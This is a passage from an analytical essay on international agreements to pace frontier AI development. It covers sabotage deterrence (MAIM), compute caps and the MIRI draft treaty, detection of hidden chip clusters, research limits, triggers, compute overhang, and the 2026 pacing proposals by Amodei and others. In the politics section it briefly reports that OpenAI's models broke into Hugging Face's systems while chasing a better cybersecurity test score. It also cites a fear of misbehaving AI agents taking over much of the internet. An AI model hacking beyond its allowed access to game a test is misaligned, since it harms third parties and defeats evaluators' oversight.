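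### Threatening to disrupt a rival's project

A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead could try to stop that rival before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because they expect devastating retaliation.

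AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises why a state's rivals have good reason to sabotage its attempt to build superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the system, it can undermine their security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threat of sabotage alone may be enough to stop a state from trying. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the possible methods as cyberattacks on AI data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

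MAIM works mostly by lowering p, the chance that a period of cheating brings a decisive lead, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment. If a secret project would otherwise have a 12% chance of gaining such a lead and rivals would stop it half the time, p falls to 6%. That is below the 7.8% at which cheating became worthwhile in the simplest example of a compute cap.

A fast or hidden jump could leave no time to act. If a state needs two months to discover a project, a month to confirm what it is and another to prepare an attack, it would be too late to stop a leader that goes from a promising model to an overwhelming one in three months. The cryptography findings are a mild example, since talks about them went on for months before the public heard anything. Sabotage also works badly once a project has produced its result, because hidden copies and knowledge of the method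 would survive.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a project pre-emptively once they saw it as an imminent threat to their survival. If so, they could act before the jump itself, in response to preparations that take longer and are harder to hide, such as the construction of an enormous data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that the right stabilising measures could help turn this impulse to sabotage into deterrence.

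This is a reasonable answer for projects that need large sites and many months. It is much weaker if a few hidden chips are enough for important research, or if the jump comes from a training run that nobody expected to be special. Espionage could reveal more than satellites can, and the companies' reportedly weak security would make it easier, but a state that relied on spies would not know what the spies had missed.

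Acting earlier also means acting on worse evidence. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty would produce a decisive lead, and a state's intelligence agencies flag 90% of those projects but also 10% of the rest. If the state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be projects that posed no such threat, and the victims might retaliate.

If sabotage were easy and carried little risk, states might use it even when a rival's lead was fairly modest, as Powell's bargaining model implies. They would then have a strong reason to hide their data centres, which would make both sabotage and inspection harder.

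## Which forms of restraint could cope with jumps and fast progress?

States that would rather not rely on threats of sabotage can try to design a better agreement. Under the condition for compliance, negotiators can reduce the temptation to cheat, the chance that cheating wins outright, the time before anyone responds to a breach, or the prize for winning, or they can make cooperation worth more. Each of the main designs changes one or two of these, and some make another one worse.

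### Falling caps and wide margins

The most obvious way to fix a compute cap is to lower it as software improves. This keeps the temptation to exceed the cap from growing, because a state that trains slightly above it gains about as much in the fifth year as in the first. But lowering the cap does little about jumps. If the parties lower it to offset steady progress and a laboratory then finds a method as good as the Transformer (a 7.2× efficiency gain by one estimate), permitted models can become seven times as efficient before the next adjustment.

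A cap set far below the dangerous level copes better with jumps than one set just below it. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's software, and the parties set the cap at 10^24. The hundredfold margin would last two years if software improved by 10× a year, and just over four at 3×. At the faster rate, a discovery worth 7.2× would cut the two years to about 14 months, which would still give the parties time to act. If the cap were half the dangerous level, the same discovery would take permitted models past that level at once.

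The margin also makes a secret breach less likely to succeed. A hidden cluster of 10,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but need about 290 days to reach 10^26. Inspectors would have more than nine months to find it after it broke the rules and before it produced anything dangerous.

However, a low cap forbids many useful models, which makes the agreement worth less to its members. Setting the cap also requires guessing where the danger begins.

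### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers' main fear is that people would lose control of such a system. The treaty would set a low, fixed cap instead of a rising one.

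| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training an older model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Running a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

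Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Running efficiently, the chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs but would find a forbidden one impractical.

The ban's compute threshold is below what leading developers were already using. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty can't recall them. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

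For a run in the middle band, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors check that the run uses only methods on an approved list. They can ask for copies of the model saved during training, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. The parties would learn from models trained in this band how fast software was improving, which they would need to know to set the cap.

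If delay would be dangerous, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on cluster size or the boundaries of permitted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it unanimously.

That is fast enough to respond to a jump, but a state whose laboratory had just made a valuable discovery would have a good reason to veto a lower cap, and the old limit would then return after a month. The parties could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both agreed to relax it, though they might not want to give one official that much power.

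A full halt has an advantage over a rising cap because it has no next step for the parties to misjudge. In the earlier example, an agreement was worth 10 to each state if neither could lawfully gain a decisive lead, but only 5.3 if each had a 5% chance of doing so in every period. A halt that removed this chance would give both states much more to lose by cheating, unless the benefits they gave up were worth even more. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan sacrifices useful AI and the American lead.

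It also has to cover nearly everyone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

Even this halt would happen in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. These are small steps of Schelling's kind, but each lets the parties check more about each other, and none requires them to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

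The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research very much. That assumption is now outdated. A year later, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. A halt signed today would probably have to control what states do with the models they have, which Scher and colleagues say would require more intrusive measures.

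### What continuous monitoring can and cannot find

Continuous monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect cheating. In the simplest version of the model, a state that would be caught and face a response after six months complies as long as cheating is worth no more than nine times as much to it as cooperation. If the response comes after one month, the limit rises to about 56 times. Faster detection helps a lot against fast but smooth progress, but much less against a jump that takes only a few weeks or breaks no rules.

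Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared sites. Inspectors would have permanent access, along with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could rerun declared work to check the declaration. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Another option in the draft is to bring the largest sites in first and the smaller ones over the following weeks. That would be easier for the inspectors, but it would give states more time to hide chips.

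Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable, because inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort, and very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. Finding hidden chips is much harder, and it gets harder as fewer chips are needed to break the rules.

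A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks unusual for such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

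Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. They conclude that inspectors could not confidently rule out that a state was hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

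These limits matter more for some caps than for others. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft treaty with three other proposals from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach each cap, using the same chips as the earlier examples.

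| Cap on training compute | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A cap of 10^27 is far easier to enforce, because breaking it within a year would take a cluster that would probably be visible in satellite images. But it is higher than any training run of early 2025, so it would have allowed developers to go beyond the models of the time. The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to three years of software progress at 10× a year, or more than six years at 3×.

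*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit the speed of a single cluster, to the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. Satellites can spot clusters of that size. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips depends much more on sales records, informers and the cooperation of domestic police. The higher limits therefore rely on the danger still being some way off, while the treaty relies on states being able to find small clusters.

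### Limits on research

Restricting research targets the source of lawful jumps and slows the software progress that weakens the cap. If the limits cut that progress to 1.5× a year, a hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years instead of two to four.

Scher and colleagues say they would rather not restrict research, but they give three reasons for doing so. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, though the parties would have time to see the agreement becoming unstable. A sudden discovery could make those computers dangerous with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs very little compute.

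Their draft would restrict better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. To check compliance, officials from both countries would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

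The evidence is divided on how much a research ban would add to a strict compute cap. Barnett's list of 36 innovations suggests that many discoveries would still be possible within the 16-chip limit. But if Forethought is right that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale, a ban would mainly protect against a discovery that breaks this pattern. Whether that protection justifies policing what scientists may study depends on how long the agreement has to last, since a rare discovery is much more likely in 30 years than in two.

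Research limits are also the hardest to verify. Inspectors can find an unfamiliar method if a developer uses it in a monitored run, but not if the developer saves it for later. States may refuse to open secret government programmes to foreign auditors, even when those programmes contain nothing forbidden. Interviews will reveal little if AI systems are doing most of the research.

### Triggers, and steps that cannot be undone

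The parties could leave AI companies free to advance until a specified trigger occurred, such as a model becoming able to carry out a serious cyberattack or a company automating most of its research. IFP favours an "if-then" version of pacing, which permits fast progress below set thresholds. This keeps cooperation valuable to states, because they give up very little until a danger is close. It also avoids relying on compute, which is a poor proxy for ability.

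An if-then agreement depends on warning signs appearing early enough. Suppose the parties set the trigger at a quarter of the effective compute they think is dangerous. If training compute stays the same and software improves by 6× a year, they have about nine months between the trigger and the danger. A single discovery worth 7.2× would take a model past both at once. Thresholds therefore work well for fast, smooth progress but badly for jumps, unless the parties set them so low that they give up much of the freedom that makes the design attractive.

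Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That is about right for entirely new abilities, but too pessimistic about abilities that current models already show in part.

Barnett adds that some mistakes can't be undone. *The Closing Window* starts its argument from how hard it is to prove that a state has deleted a dangerous model. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Even if tamper-proof records covered the whole run, somebody might extract a copy by measuring the hardware from outside, and the developer would be best placed to do so.

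Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, which is much more intrusive than watching the large clusters that can train one. A trigger that goes off after training is therefore too late for this kind of danger.

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. They could repair broken monitoring or weak enforcement, and a state that refused inspections could later accept them. Recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult, and undoing an algorithmic advance or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. There is also no clear line to stop at, because developers may discover only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return.

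This is a serious problem for incremental restraint, since small steps are useful mainly because each side can respond to a bad one. If each step has a 5% chance of producing a model that should never have been built, four steps have about a 19% chance of producing at least one, however quickly the parties stop afterwards.

The argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive gradually. A model only slightly better at designing weapons than its predecessor may do limited damage even if copies survive, and defenders may have time to adapt. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about jumps. The case for if-then rules depends on the last safe model being similar enough to the first dangerous one for tests to give a warning. Barnett's case assumes only that there is a reasonable chance it won't be, and that the result would be very bad.

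They can agree on what to do first. Barnett recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, fit new ones with location tracking, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, and make companies report what their models can do. None of these measures stops anyone from training a model. An if-then agreement would need most of them too, because a trigger is useless if nobody can tell whether a company has reached it, or whether the company then stopped.

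### A smaller prize

Sharing the benefits of AI makes cooperation more valuable and can make winning less valuable. In the earlier example, the agreement broke once cheating had a 7.8% chance of bringing a decisive lead. If sharing makes cooperation 50% more valuable, the agreement holds until that chance reaches 12.8%. If sharing instead halves the value of winning, the limit rises to 15.6%. Reducing what a winner could gain would therefore be especially useful, but it is harder to promise credibly, because a state that had gained a decisive lead could keep the benefits for itself.

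Benefits that arrive before anyone wins the AI race are easier to believe in. Under the draft treaty, members can keep using AI chips and normally get approval to buy more from each other, while outsiders are normally refused. A state expelled for cheating immediately loses its supply.

Sharing can also help a state prepare to cheat. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, use imported equipment to build up its own chip industry, and then leave. They would therefore require both the United States and China to approve every transfer of chip-making equipment. Chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer.

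### Does holding back compute store up a jump?

A common objection to compute caps is that they create an overhang, or unused capacity that builds up under a limit. Companies keep buying chips and scientists keep finding better methods, but nobody may use them in a large training run. When the agreement collapses or one state withdraws, developers could use all of that capacity at once, so progress that would have been fast but smooth comes as a jump.

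The size of the jump would depend on what else the agreement limits. Suppose an agreement lasts four years and that, without other restrictions, the stock of chips would double every year and software would improve 6× a year. Suppose also that limits on chip production would cut the growth in chips to 10% a year, and limits on research would cut software progress to 1.5× a year. The table shows how much the largest possible training run would exceed the largest permitted one in effective compute by the end, if the two were equal at the start.

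| What the agreement limits | Jump stored under a fixed cap | Jump stored under a cap that falls to offset software |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16× | 21,000× |
| Training and chip production | 1.5× | 1,900× |
| Training and research | 16× | 81× |
| Training, chip production and research | 1.5× | 7× |

Under a fixed compute cap, only unused chips build up, because permitted models already use the better software. The standard way to keep software progress from eroding the cap is to lower it over time, but then the software gains build up too. This makes the overhang far worse unless the parties also restrict research.

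These figures probably exaggerate the problem with limiting only training. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still want many to serve customers. Software would probably improve more slowly without larger experiments. But undiscovered methods that work best at large scale would become more valuable as the stock of chips grew.

The draft treaty addresses this objection by allowing the United States and China to cap AI chip production, so that no state can build up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. The cap would still allow old chips to be replaced and the total to grow modestly. But the treaty would start with an overhang, because it limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP while leaving in place the chips used for much larger ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a breakout might therefore take little time. If the world dismantled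 its chips and chip factories, a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI. The researchers think good monitoring makes dismantling unnecessary.

Even a large overhang need not favour the state that breaks out, because its rival has also been stockpiling chips and can start a large training run as soon as it finds out. With continuous monitoring, the first state might be only days or weeks ahead. The danger is greater if one side has many more chips, if it has hidden a better algorithm, or if a lead of a few weeks is enough to win.

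The objection also wrongly treats an overhang as extra progress. In the first row of the table, chips and software together improve 21,000-fold in four years, and without any agreement companies would have used those gains as they came. The agreement delays that progress, at the risk of making it more abrupt. AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, which is mildly reassuring, but its survey was not about technologies that a treaty had held back.

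If the agreement ends by consent, the parties can avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in small steps and testing models at each one. The overhang is therefore mainly an argument against caps likely to collapse suddenly and against limiting only training.

### The politics of pacing in 2026

The proposals that companies and governments have discussed in 2026 are much milder. "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not propose a limit. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports more than 1,300 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

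The subject had become more urgent after an accident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that was more capable than OpenAI's but behaved as badly might take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

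His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. As he outlined it, the plan sets no compute cap, step size or trigger.

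Amodei ranked the options for agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argued that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That is reasonable if progress is smooth, but if a decisive ability lies just ahead, a small difference in speed could determine who gets it first.

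Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, supported the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators and companies didn't need to wait for a new law to work on safety. But ABC News also reported resistance from President Trump, whose administration does not want to lose its lead over China.

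David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and already a critic, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Others suspect Anthropic's motives. Futurism called it convenient that the company raised the idea of a pause in June, shortly after overtaking OpenAI as the world's most valuable AI company.

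On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making AI more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

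A waiting period could limit recursive self-improvement by setting a minimum length for each cycle. Suppose each new model doubles software efficiency and is the only thing that can speed up work on the next. A 90-day wait would then allow only about four doublings a year, or a 17× gain, however capable the models become. A 60-day wait would allow six doublings, or nearly 70×. A two-week wait would allow 26, which is too many to limit progress in practice.

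A company can easily weaken even the longer waits by using its previous model in the meantime, or by combining several improvements into one larger release. Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier. And the rule does nothing about a single generation that turns out to be far better than expected.

Some critics want much more restraint. Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the 14-day promise, he says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He asks readers to imagine that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18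 months.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American export controls on chips. This would help preserve the American lead, but China would gain less from such an agreement than from the draft treaty, whose members can normally buy chips from each other.

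Talks between the two governments have not publicly addressed any of these questions. The incident channel is their most concrete result, and the two presidents still disagreed about global rules as of the Shenzhen meeting in November. The channel could still be useful for incremental restraint, because a state whose model had suddenly improved could use it to explain a lawful jump before its rival mistook the jump for a breach.
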